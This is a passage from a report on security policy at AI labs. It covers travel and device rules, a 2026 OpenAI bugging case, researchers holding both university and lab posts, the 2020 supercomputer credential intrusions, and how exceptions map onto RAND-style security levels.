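Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an August 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, on how easily a stranger can read sensitive information. Testers acting as intruders visited 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes.

The sponsor, 3M, sells privacy filters for screens, so it had an obvious interest in high figures, although that doesn't make them wrong. The setting matters more here, because the testers posed as temporary workers inside offices, where they could walk past many desks and look at papers as well as screens. They needed to find only one careless employee. A passenger on a plane may have ten hours to watch, but he can see only one or two screens and can't go looking for a better one. The 91 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the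 chance that someone will read a researcher's screen on a flight, which could be higher or lower depending on what she opens.

The experiment does support a more modest conclusion, that people who look like they belong can read a great deal before anyone objects. At a conference, that includes everyone with a badge. A privacy filter blocks the view from the next seat but not from directly behind, so it is safer not to open unpublished work in public.

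### The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Travel plans can be a target. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Alfozan allegedly had no authority to use the room or attend meetings there.

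According to a court filing reported by AsiaOne, Alfozan allegedly used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly tried to identify which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

No court has found any of this to be true. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and has not been charged with espionage (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027.

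The two sides still disagree about what the evidence shows. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports a defence motion's claim that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that they also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The accusation and OpenAI's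 statement could both be true, because many confidential files contain none of these.

Even if Alfozan did search for the documents, he could have had an innocent reason. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Someone considering such a job might want to know about his employer's dealings with the country. Nobody has publicly accused him of planning to interfere with an executive's trip.

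The allegation is still useful to a security team because it describes something that would be easy to do at many companies. Someone who knows when an executive will be in Riyadh and for which meeting can arrange an airport inspection, a visit to her hotel room or a conversation that seems to happen by chance. An insider may be able to collect these travel details from calendars and briefing notes without breaking into anything.

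A lab that restricts itineraries to the people who need them has to apply the same restriction to its AI search tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a whole codebase can reveal material its user isn't allowed to open, and the same could happen with travel documents. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether OpenAI's tool showed Alfozan anything he couldn't have opened himself.

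The case also shows how hard it is to judge risk from an employee's personal travel. Prosecutors cited his one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia as a sign that he might flee. His lawyers answered that 96 of his 138 airline bookings since January 2021 were one-way, according to Slashdot, and that he was going for about two months of paternity leave. By that count, a lab that treated one-way tickets as a warning sign would have flagged about 70 percent of his bookings. A lab would do better to suspend access for anyone on long leave, at home or abroad, because they have no work that would justify the risk.

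### Rules on travel

AI labs have published little about their travel rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include limits on researchers' travel in the measures for their top two security levels.

China has reportedly gone further than most. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. They reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them as a bargaining chip. The report described instructions to individuals, not a general ban.

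Keeping staff from travelling protects what they know, but it restricts their private lives and cuts them off from conferences where they learn and recruit colleagues. A lab elsewhere would struggle to forbid a holiday, and staff might resign if it tried. The lab has a much stronger claim to decide which company devices leave the country and what those devices can access.

Universities tend to offer advice on travel. MIT's *Four things to know about research security* lists travelling abroad, accepting gifts and informal international collaborations among the activities for which the university has compiled requirements and guidance. It encourages staff to ask for help with situations that need extra care. A lab could do the same for low-risk trips, but someone with access to unpublished methods needs a firm answer before travelling.

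A travel request needs to list the destination, dates, devices, permissions and the person who will cover the traveller's work. The approval should expire on the day the traveller returns. The lab should guard the requests closely, since together they show where its researchers are going.

### One conference under four policies

Suppose a researcher flies abroad for a six-day (144-hour) conference trip while a large training run she helps manage is in progress. The lab could give her full access, or it could lend her a nearly empty laptop and either keep her normal permissions, let her only view results, or remove her access and put a colleague on call.

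| Policy | Cost to the lab | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full access on her usual laptop | Almost nothing in advance | Loss of saved files, and of everything her login opens |
| Loaned laptop with her normal permissions | A spare laptop and a few hours of preparation | Loss of everything her login opens once she signs in |
| View-only access | The same, plus a colleague to make repairs | Exposure of the results and anything else on the page |
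| No access, with a colleague on call | Handover notes and on-call pay | What she knows, says or carries on her phone |

**Full access** would let her repair the run if it fails, but only for part of the trip. Two 11-hour flights and five nights of eight hours' sleep take up 62 hours, or 43 percent of it, before she attends any talks. She might have internet access on the plane, but she would be repairing the run next to strangers. The lab needs another engineer for those hours anyway, so the argument for full access is weaker than it seems.

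A **loaned laptop** is the cheapest improvement. An officer who copies its disk gets the researcher's slides and perhaps some published papers. After the trip, the lab can erase or retire the laptop without disturbing her work. The lab shouldn't reconnect it to the internal network before doing so, and probably shouldn't reuse it at all after a trip to a high-risk destination, since erasing the disk may not remove a hidden chip. At an assumed $1,500 each, 50 laptops would cost $75,000.

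The loaned laptop doesn't limit what she can access once she logs in, however. If someone tampers with it in her hotel room and she then signs in to the cluster, the intruder can do whatever she can. Labs could easily assume the laptop is safe because it is empty. Her phone can also undo the benefit of carrying an empty laptop if it still receives work messages or holds months of them.

**View-only access** lets the researcher monitor a run without being able to change it or read its code. If she sees that the error rate has stopped falling, she can ask a colleague to fix it. The status page may still reveal too much, and an officer could ask her to open it. The lab can reduce the page to one line stating whether the run is working, has stopped or needs a decision. That line would be of little use to a thief, and she could get it by text message instead.

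With **no access**, the lab depends on a colleague who understands the run. An on-call engineer at an extra $1,000 a day would cost $6,000 over the trip, about as much as 11 minutes of idle cluster time at the earlier estimate of $32,500 an hour. The researcher may need a day to write handover notes, which is hard to spare just before a conference, but the notes would also help if she fell ill.

If the lab suspends her account, the security team also doesn't have to guess whether a foreign login is hers, because any attempt to use the account during the trip is almost certainly hostile. The main remaining risk is what she might reveal in conversation. The colleague may phone her with a question that the notes don't answer, and explaining a training method in a hotel lobby could reveal more than a stolen laptop would. Before the trip, they can agree on which decisions might come up and number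 the options for each, so that she only has to choose a number.

For most trips, the best choice is for the researcher to take a loaned laptop without cluster access and have a colleague on call. She can also have a one-line status page if she wants it. The hardest case is a small lab where nobody else can repair her run. Even there, she needs only the on-call engineer's narrow permission to restart approved jobs. She could use it on the loaned laptop through a temporary account that expires when she flies home.

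## Researchers who hold a university post and a lab post

A professor who works at both a university and an AI lab goes back to another organisation's network every week, whereas a conference trip ends within days. There is little public evidence on the security of these dual appointments. It consists mainly of university rules, a 2018 debate about whether professors should take such posts at all, and a wave of intrusions at academic supercomputers that did not involve AI labs.

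### Four arrangements

A researcher in a split post works for both employers all year. The AI researcher Yann LeCun joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013 and stayed on at New York University (NYU) as a part-time professor, according to Meta's *Yann LeCun*. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018) reported that he was by then spending 80 percent of his time at the company. He has since left Meta. The World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun* lists him as executive chairman of another company, AMI Labs, and still as a professor at NYU.

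Some joint appointments leave researchers with few university duties. Matthews (2018), in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*, quotes Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London who took a joint post at the London lab DeepMind so he could do research full time without other academic duties. DeepMind also hired seven Oxford academics in 2014, three of whom remained professors at Oxford.

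A professor on leave works for a company for a fixed period and keeps their university post. Facebook (2021) says it hired its visiting scientists as short-term employees. One of them, Tianyin Xu of the University of Illinois, told Facebook that new computer science professors commonly spend 6 to 12 months in industry before they start teaching. Leave can also become permanent. Lada Adamic went to Facebook for a sabbatical year and stayed, according to Meta (2021).

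A part-time consultant keeps her university job and advises the lab for a limited number of days. MIT lets faculty with consulting privileges use some of the institute's time for this and has rules on which activities they must report. A consultant has a contract with the lab rather than a post there, but if she needs a login to read its code, most of the same problems arise.

A doctoral student can also work for both a university and a lab. In 2018 Facebook planned to support PhD students who did research with both their professors and FAIR, its AI research lab, according to GeekWire. Such students need to publish more than anyone else in these arrangements, because they have to write a thesis, and they are in the weakest position to argue with either employer.

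AI100, a Stanford study of AI, cites a count of 131 AI faculty who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 and another 90 who reduced their academic roles to work there. About two in five of those who moved kept some university role. Some professors told Fortune in 2025 that companies and universities agree on dual posts as often as before, but one at NYU said dual posts have become rarer because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment.

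### The 2018 argument over dual affiliation

LeCun defended split posts, which Facebook called "dual affiliation", when the company extended them to more universities in 2018. He said that Facebook hired only one or two people from each university, so departments could carry on. He also told Fortune (2018) that similar arrangements had long existed in law and medicine, and that professors gained resources such as engineering support. GeekWire quotes him as saying that Facebook was "not too possessive about IP" (intellectual property), an attitude that let work move more easily between the company and universities.

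Ben Recht, a Berkeley professor, and two colleagues replied in a blog post, "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that the model harms students and holds back research and innovation. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested splitting professors' time equally instead of giving the company 80 percent. Every critic Axios interviewed preferred that companies fund more university research. Martin Stratmann, president of Germany's Max Planck Society, told Matthews that his institutes allowed no joint appointments because they wanted to set their own rules, including on ethics.

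In these accounts, the two sides argued about teaching and scientific independence and hardly mentioned theft. That makes sense for Facebook in 2018, because LeCun said the company had no interest in stopping others from using its technology. A professor who took an idea back to campus therefore did it little harm. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a lab that keeps its training methods secret, because a researcher who takes those methods back to campus has leaked them.

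The comparison with medicine is also weaker for such a lab. A surgeon can teach an operation without identifying the patient, but an AI professor's students want to learn how to train models well, which is what the lab wants to keep secret.

One of LeCun's reasons has become stronger. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago says AI research has fixed costs that few academic institutions can cover. A professor may therefore want a lab post mainly for the computing power, which a lab can sometimes provide without employing her.

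### What a second employer adds

The university gives the professor another laptop, another mail account and often a login to its own cluster. University administrators whom the lab has never vetted run these systems, and they can typically reset her password, restore deleted mail and install software on the laptop.

She also shares the university's systems with many other people. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the University of Bath had 25,000 users in 2020, 20,000 of them students. Half of the 400 people who used its supercomputer were students. A university has to give its students access, but a lab could not open its own network to so many people.

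The security of the machines also varies. Caltech's *Research Security Expectations* offers advanced malware detection for computers the institute owns, and asks people who do research on their own computers to turn on Microsoft Defender or something comparable. Duke University's *Personal Devices* asks team members who use their own computers to review a list of good practices and attest that they follow them. A professor's "university laptop" may therefore be a personal one, with the risks of private downloads.

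Students and visitors pose more of a risk to research insights than to model weights. Participants in the workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consistently ranked human intelligence, the collection of secrets from people, as the top threat. They worried in particular about staff accidentally revealing secrets in casual conversation or conference talks. A researcher has reason to be suspicious if a stranger at the lab asks why her last training run worked, but answering the same question from a stranger after a campus lecture is part of her job.

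Universities and their funders also expect openness. Caltech notes that American federal sponsors and most journals require researchers to make their data available. If a professor mixes lab data into a university project, she may later have to break either the funder's rule or the lab's.

The university account can also outlast the lab job. An ordinary employee who leaves for a rival hands back her laptop and loses her mailbox, but a professor who changes companies and stays at her university keeps her students, university mail and shared folders, along with anything from the old lab that has ended up in them.

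### Stolen logins at European supercomputers

In May 2020 intruders broke into academic supercomputers across Europe. *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that they attacked nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres using logins stolen from members of academic institutions. Many researchers had accounts at several centres, which put them in much the same position as a professor with two employers.

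They logged in with SSH keys, which come in two halves. A researcher keeps the private half on her own computer and copies the public half to every system she wants to use. Anyone who steals the private half can enter all of those systems unless a passphrase protects it, and the standard software accepts a blank passphrase. Her computer usually also stores files that James Davenport, who led the response at Bath, calls "the answer to a villain's prayer". They list the systems she has visited and sometimes include instructions for reaching others.

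His account shows that the problem spread quickly and that warnings about it travelled poorly. Staff at ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, heard of the danger from the machine's manufacturer, Cray, whose German office had passed on word from a centre in Jülich. Bath's team learned of ARCHER's trouble late on Monday 11 May, from an email with a weak subject line that a manager on paternity leave had forwarded. By Tuesday afternoon the team had found an account with onward access to Bath's supercomputer. On Wednesday morning Davenport learned that the mail system was classifying the team's messages about the incident as spam. That afternoon the team concluded that intruders had compromised the supercomputer and took it offline for nine days.

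Davenport told his university that the intruders were thought to have arrived by "leapfrogging" from other centres where Bath's users had accounts. The security team at the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), which supports computing for research, had similarly found that an attacker was "hopping from one victim to another" with stolen SSH credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Together, these statements are good evidence that the attackers used stolen logins to move between institutions.

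WeLiveSecurity (2020) reports that EGI's team could not confirm how the attackers first stole the credentials, and that there were also victims in China and North America. The attackers appeared to want the machines for mining cryptocurrency, but Davenport suspected that this might be camouflage. Bath found no evidence either way on whether they had taken anything. EGI (2020) said it had no evidence that the attacks had affected data centres in its federation.

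Centres that had escaped the attacks still had to act. The Flemish supercomputer centre (VSC) had found nothing abnormal, but its *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that it would revoke every key uploaded before that date. RWTH Aachen University's *Statement on attacks on high-performance computing systems* (2020) advised people with accounts at affected centres to change the passwords and keys stored there and not to use them anywhere else. These measures were blunt, but centres have few others because, as Davenport points out, an administrator can see the public half of a user's key but can't tell whether she protects the private half or which computers she keeps it on.

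An AI lab would have the same blind spot if a professor kept a lab key on a university server, perhaps to make copying data easier. A thief who found the key would connect from the campus where she works, so the login might not look odd. Requiring a hardware login key and checking the device before each connection would probably stop this thief, but the lab would lose that protection if it exempted the university server so that she could start lab jobs from campus.

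The lab might also be the last to hear about an intrusion. In 2020, warnings spread poorly even among supercomputer centres that shared mailing lists. A university that finds an intruder on a professor's computer will check whether student records or medical data were exposed, but may not know to tell her other employer.

None of the incidents cited here involved a breach of an AI lab through a dual appointment. That is weak evidence that such posts are safe, partly because of this gap in reporting. The supercomputer intrusions show that the route exists between academic institutions, but they are no basis for estimating how often anyone has used it to reach a company.

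### When two employers' rules collide

Caltech tells researchers to use Caltech accounts on any device where they do Caltech business, and to use those accounts for nothing else. A lab may forbid outside accounts on its laptops, as Okta did with personal Google profiles after its 2023 breach. A professor who answered a Caltech student's email on her lab laptop would then break one rule or the other. Carrying two laptops solves the problem. Caltech's rule also helps the lab, because it keeps lab business out of Caltech's mail.

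The University of Utah goes further and requires its security software on any computer used for university business, whoever owns it. Some researchers objected, and the University of Utah's *Vice President for Research (VPR) Statement on Research Security* (2024) sets out to answer them. Its questions suggest what worried them:

- whether the software would limit academic freedom
- whether it would spy on them
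- whether it could copy or delete their data
- whether they could still have administrator rights on their own machines

Utah replies that the software does not track people's activity or copy their files. It does routinely search computers for medical record and Social Security numbers, and records which machine held them. That may be reasonable on a university computer, but few labs could accept another organisation's software searching a lab laptop, where the files might include unpublished training code. However, a researcher who keeps refusing the software may lose access to university resources.

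A second laptop solves this problem too. Phones are harder to deal with, because Utah does not currently require the software on phones or tablets. A professor can therefore follow Utah's rule and still have both employers' mail on one phone, where it is easy to send a file from the wrong account.

Extra hardware doesn't settle who owns a researcher's work. The University of Utah owns the data and materials that its research activities produce, unless a written agreement says otherwise. A lab's contract is likely to give the lab ownership of what its employees invent for it. If a professor has an idea on a Saturday that draws on both jobs, each employer may have a claim. Both would probably want to see her notes to settle the matter, and the university's lawyers would then see the lab's secret.

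MIT's rules on AI tools create a smaller conflict. MIT forbids staff to put unpublished papers or research results into public AI services it has not licensed, which included ChatGPT when the guidance was published. A professor who also worked for OpenAI would use the company's models in that job but could not put unpublished MIT work into the public version.

### One professor with two laptops

Suppose a professor spends three days a week at a lab and two at her university. Each employer has given her a laptop. She keeps one calendar, on her university account, so students can book meetings. She is writing a paper with a university colleague, and she supervises a doctoral student who also works at the lab one day a week.

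| Shared item | What may cross | What is likely to cross | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laptops | Published papers and cleared slides | A lab login on the university laptop, when the other one is at home | The lab, if it checks devices at login |
| One calendar | Blocks of time marked "busy" | Meeting titles, names and links to documents | University administrators, and anyone who can view the calendar |
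| Paper draft | Text and results that the lab has cleared | Comments and old versions that mention lab work | The co-author, and a lab reviewer who reads more than the final text |
| Joint student | Public methods and general skills | Hints about what did and didn't work at the lab | Probably nobody |

Laptops are the easiest part of a dual appointment to secure. If the lab's services accept only enrolled devices, a researcher cannot log in to them from her university laptop. This will annoy her, but she will learn to carry the lab laptop.

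A researcher's calendar can leak information about the lab and is easy to overlook. An entry such as "data filtering results, with the pre-training team" shows what the lab is working on and who is doing it. A month of entries shows when the team is busiest and when the researcher travels. The lab can't audit a calendar on the university's system, so it has to keep details out of the invitations it sends there. It would be better to keep two calendars that share only "busy" blocks, which most calendar software allows.

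Neither employer wants the paper draft on the other's system. Duke, for example, tells staff who handle its data to use the university's services instead of personal file storage or personal accounts on code-sharing sites. A lab would want the same for its data, so moving the draft to the professor's private folder would break both sets of rules. It is simpler to keep the paper on the university's system and add lab material only after the lab has cleared it. Comments on the draft need the same care, because the co-author would see a margin note such as "we tried this at work and it failed" even if a reviewer read only the finished paper.

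The student is the hardest case, because a very short hint can reveal a lot. If the lab has tested 20 versions of a method at $50,000 each and only one worked, someone who tried them in random order would need 10.5 tests on average, at a cost of $525,000. If the professor says "start with the seventh", the cost falls to $50,000. She may not intend to reveal anything, because good supervisors steer students away from dead ends.

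The student has legitimate access to the lab one day a week, which makes it even harder to separate what she learned there from what she learned at the university. She may forget whether something came up in a lab meeting or a university seminar, and no log would record which it was.

### Separating the two jobs

Separate machines and accounts for each job cost little and are the best value. They would have blocked much of the movement that Davenport describes, provided that no login for one employer was stored on the other's equipment. They also settle most of the conflicts between Caltech-style or Utah-style rules and a lab's own. But they separate only files and logins, and a professor still remembers what she learned at one job when she works at the other.

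A written boundary between a researcher's university topics and her lab topics addresses some of the risk from what she remembers. When LeCun joined Facebook, he told the NYU Center for Data Science that he was working on subjects he couldn't pursue in industry, such as computational neuroscience and robotics. A professor who studies neuroscience on campus and language models at the lab has fewer chances to mix the two. But universities and labs often hire the same person for the same expertise.

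Defining the boundary with a list of forbidden topics would reveal to the university what the lab is secretly working on. The lab could instead agree on a list of projects that she may pursue on campus, and discuss any additions with her. It could also limit her to one project at the lab, so that she has less to keep separate.

In publication review, someone at the lab reads the professor's drafts before she submits them. This should catch careless disclosures in finished papers. However, reviewers can recognise a secret only if they know it, so the lab has to tell them about work they would not otherwise see. Review also misses lectures, conversations and answers to questions. If review takes two weeks, the professor has to finish each paper two weeks before the conference deadline, and people who are running late will be tempted to skip it. DeepMind's spokeswoman did not answer when Matthews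 asked in 2018 whether the company restricted what staff with joint posts could publish.

A lab can't apply the other security measures to an outside post it doesn't know about, so it needs researchers to disclose these posts, even though disclosure prevents nothing directly. Pernin, Weinbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Research Security in Science and Technology*, treat transparency and disclosure as one of three pillars of research security, alongside governance and the protection of results. MIT's annual reporting season for outside activities is in May. A lab that relied on a similar yearly form might not learn for 11 months about a post that began in June, so it would do better to require notice before a post starts.

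Someone also has to act on what researchers disclose. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge neuroscientist, passed data on tens of millions of Facebook users to the parent company of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. He told Matthews that neither his manager nor his colleagues had raised ethical objections to the arrangement. The university would not comment on his account.

A ban on access to model weights should apply to anyone who holds another research post, rather than to part-time staff. An employee who works three days a week to care for a child has no second employer, while a professor on unpaid leave may work at the lab full time and return to campus in a year. Banning part-time staff is easy to enforce, since most researchers need results more often than the weights, but it would restrict the first person and miss the second. Neither rule protects insights, which are the greater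 risk in a dual appointment.

### Supervised access instead of a lab post

Some professors need a lab's models or computing power more than they need a job there. A lab could give them supervised access without hiring them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe how such access might work for independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three online workshops. Google supported the project.

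The report uses three levels of access. At the lowest, the outsider can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, she can see some of its internal workings and may be able to adjust it with further training. The highest level includes the weights, the training data and detailed documents about the model's design. Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each kind of access and consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous overall.

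The ratings for training data are especially relevant to a professor. The risk is rated high for both accidental exposure and "capability reconstruction", which means learning enough about how a model was made to build a similar one. All the ratings are indicative and are based on research, reported incidents and expert opinion.

Adapted to a university researcher, their controls could work like this:

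1. She proposes a specific question, and the lab grants the lowest level of access that can answer it.
2. The lab screens her and checks the security of the equipment she will use.
3. She works in an environment that the lab runs and from which she can't export files.
4. The lab records her sessions, and its staff check her results before releasing them.
5. Her credentials expire automatically when the project ends.

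This would suit someone studying how a model represents grammar, for example, who needs to run experiments on the weights but can leave with only a few charts. It would also have prevented the best-known leak involving outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta's main mistake was to hand out copies it could not take back. Hurel and colleagues class the leak as accidental exposure.

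Supervised access suits a professor much less well if the lab wants her to improve its training methods, because she would have to learn the existing ones first. The no-export environment stops her from taking files, but she would still know the methods when she left, so she would effectively be an insider without an employee's contract.

The contract is a problem too. Hurel and colleagues make the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for many of the controls, including security training and notice of breaches. A professor who promises to look after her own laptop still can't promise that the university's administrators will report an intrusion, so the university would have to sign as well.

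### The academic-freedom objection

Topic limits and publication review can also make a professor less useful to the public. In *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Saurabh Bagchi of Purdue University argues that people with an industrial affiliation are often not free to discuss weaknesses in the company's products. One of his examples is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so he could talk openly about the dangers of AI. If many leading professors depend on labs, there may be fewer independent experts to criticise those labs when something goes wrong.

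Utah replies to its researchers that security software only protects data and equipment and leaves them free to choose their subjects. That argument is convincing for separate laptops and accounts, which don't affect what a professor may say, but not for publication review, in which the lab reads her conclusions before anyone else does.

Professors with split posts have tended to play down the problem. Jitendra Malik, who joined Facebook from Berkeley, told Axios that the company didn't stop researchers from publishing results that reflected badly on it. Shanahan had worried about losing his independence, but after a year at DeepMind he said "so far, so good". Zoubin Ghahramani, then chief scientist at Uber and a Cambridge professor, said he would speak out if the company broke his ethical standards. All three knew their own situations, but they were talking about their current employers,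 and DeepMind's spokeswoman supplied Shanahan's statement. They were also speaking in 2018, when companies published more of their AI research.

A narrower form of review would answer much of the objection. The lab could be allowed to remove its own confidential information within a fixed time, say 14 days, but not to change or delay anything else. An outside academic whom both employers trust could settle disputes. The lab could still abuse this right by calling an embarrassing result confidential, but the professor could appeal.

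She can also turn down the lab job if she dislikes the terms. Her student may not have that choice, particularly if the lab funds her supervisor. Before the student starts, the university and the lab could agree in writing that the student's thesis will use only public or already cleared material. The student could then finish it even if the lab ended her job or her supervisor left for another company.

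## The protection level at which each exception has to end

An exception that makes sense at a lab worried about criminals may be indefensible at one that has to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list specific measures for each of the five security levels for insights, so the level at which each exception has to end can be found. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 4 also follows the rules of levels 1 to 3.

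None of the measures deals with outside employment. The last column of the table is therefore an inference from rules written for other purposes.

| Level | Personal devices | Remote work | Travel | University post (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discouraged for sensitive data, but the lab relies on trust | Allowed | No specific rule | Compatible |
| 2 | Allowed under central management | Allowed, but not over unprotected Wi-Fi | No specific rule | Compatible, with lab accounts for lab work |
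| 3 | Banned for work on insights | Allowed on company devices | No specific rule | Compatible, with a lab laptop and a narrow project |
| 4 | Banned, even for messages about insights | Only from approved fixed locations | Needs approval, with limits on high-risk destinations | Difficult, and only with disclosure and publication review |
| 5 | Banned | Banned | Some roles may be barred from some destinations | Incompatible with access to the most sensitive insights |

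At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would allow remote access only from a small set of "approved, static office locations" with physical, network and monitoring controls. That excludes hotels and shared desks. They don't discuss whether a room in someone's home could qualify, but the word "office" suggests not, and few researchers would want their employer monitoring a room in their house. So working from home probably ends at level 4, and working from a second company office ends at level 5.

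Weights have to come off laptops earlier, at level 2 in RAND's 2024 report. Labs at that level keep them only on servers, which staff reach from the internal network or through a VPN. Staff also have to use a hardware key, either for every sensitive action or again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. At level 3, authorised staff can read the weight files directly only on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. A researcher at home could still run experiments on the weights through a restricted interface.

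The two reports may differ on personal devices. At level 3 of the 2024 scale, "personal devices" must install critical security updates within two days, which implies that a lab may allow them, though the phrase could also mean work computers assigned to one person. If it means employees' own machines, a lab whose researchers used their own laptops could reach level 3 for weights but not for insights.

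### Where the levels come from

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grouped defences into bundles meant to stop each class of attacker, then adjusted them using ratings from their expert workshop. They describe the result as a rough "center of mass" of expert judgement and published research. Placing the ban on personal devices at level 3 instead of level 2 is therefore an informed opinion. The study did not compare theft rates at labs with and without the ban.

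Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. It describes what a lab would probably need if it wanted to protect a particular insight from a particular class of attacker. They leave it to the lab to decide which insights are worth protecting, warn against using the levels as a compliance checklist, and accept that a lab may reach the same goal in a slightly different way.

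A lab that let one researcher use her own laptop would therefore not automatically fall below level 3, but it would need a substitute safeguard that protected insights equally well. Such a safeguard is hard to find, because the level 3 rule excludes personal devices even where a remote desktop would work.

A lab can also protect different insights at different levels. Whether an exception has to end depends on the most sensitive material its holder can open, not on the lab's strictest level. A researcher who can open only level 2 material can use a managed personal phone even if the lab keeps its best training method at level 4, as long as the lab actually separates the two levels.

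Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this separation with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data it uses.

- At level 1 she opens the other team's repository, as any employee could, and reads the whole recipe.
- At level 2 the head of that team gives her a summary.
- At level 3 someone on the team writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before.
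- At level 4 two people have to approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.
- At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Staff hand over the summary on a storage device, with two people present.

Suppose an attacker controls Chen's personal laptop. At level 1 the attacker gets the recipe, but at level 2 only the summary and her team's files, which is a much smaller loss. A lab that can't yet take away personal laptops can therefore reduce the damage by limiting what their owners can open.

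### A university post at each level

The top two levels contain the measures closest to a rule on dual appointments. At level 4, staff with access to the most sensitive insights must disclose possible conflicts of interest, and the lab reviews publications that might touch on sensitive work. At level 5, staff need a government clearance or equivalent vetting and work in only one of the most sensitive compartments. How these and other measures apply to a professor who also works at a lab is inferred below, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues might draw the lines elsewhere.

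At level 2 she can keep both jobs with little trouble. The lab forbids staff to send sensitive insights through personal email or messaging apps it doesn't manage, and a university mailbox should count as one of these channels. When she leaves, the lab has her confirm that she has returned or deleted any data in her personal accounts, and it would need to ask about her university account too.

At Level 3, she couldn't use her university laptop for lab work, even though the university owns and manages it, because only machines managed by the lab may connect. She would also sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment she enters. Each compartment has a codeword, and the lab treats the list of their meanings as sensitive, so it couldn't show the university a full description of her work.

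At level 4 she would have to disclose the university post, and she couldn't do lab work in her campus office unless the lab approved and monitored the office. The lab would also check building-entry logs, travel and the content of communications for unusual behaviour by staff who handle critical insights. It can't see her university email, and the university would have good reason to refuse a request for access. So the lab would have to accept a gap in its monitoring or keep her away from critical insights. The second choice is easier to defend, and it would still let a professor advise on less sensitive projects.

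Holding an academic post and a lab post at the same time looks unworkable at level 5 for anyone who knows the most sensitive insights. Staff may discuss them only in approved secure areas, and the lab may require staff to live on or next to the site. A professor who teaches related subjects twice a week would have to keep the insights out of every answer she gave. Holding the posts consecutively might be possible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, where appropriate, for staff who move between top compartments, and a lab could ask for something similar before a researcher returned to campus. But a cooling-off period only helps with insights that lose their value quickly.

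### What companies and the EU have promised

Anthropic used to make security a condition of building more capable models. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this included a commitment to pause if the measures weren't ready in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

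In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which it designed against non-state attackers. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

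A promise to reach level 4 could also leave the exception for personal laptops in place. Anthropic's recommendation concerns the theft or modification of models and their weights, so a lab could follow it and still protect its training methods at level 2, where researchers may use their own laptops.

Anthropic does not mention employees' own devices, remote work or outside posts when it sets out its plans, risk reports and governance. Its conflict-of-interest rules bar the outside experts who review its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. A similar disclosure rule for its own researchers would cover university posts.

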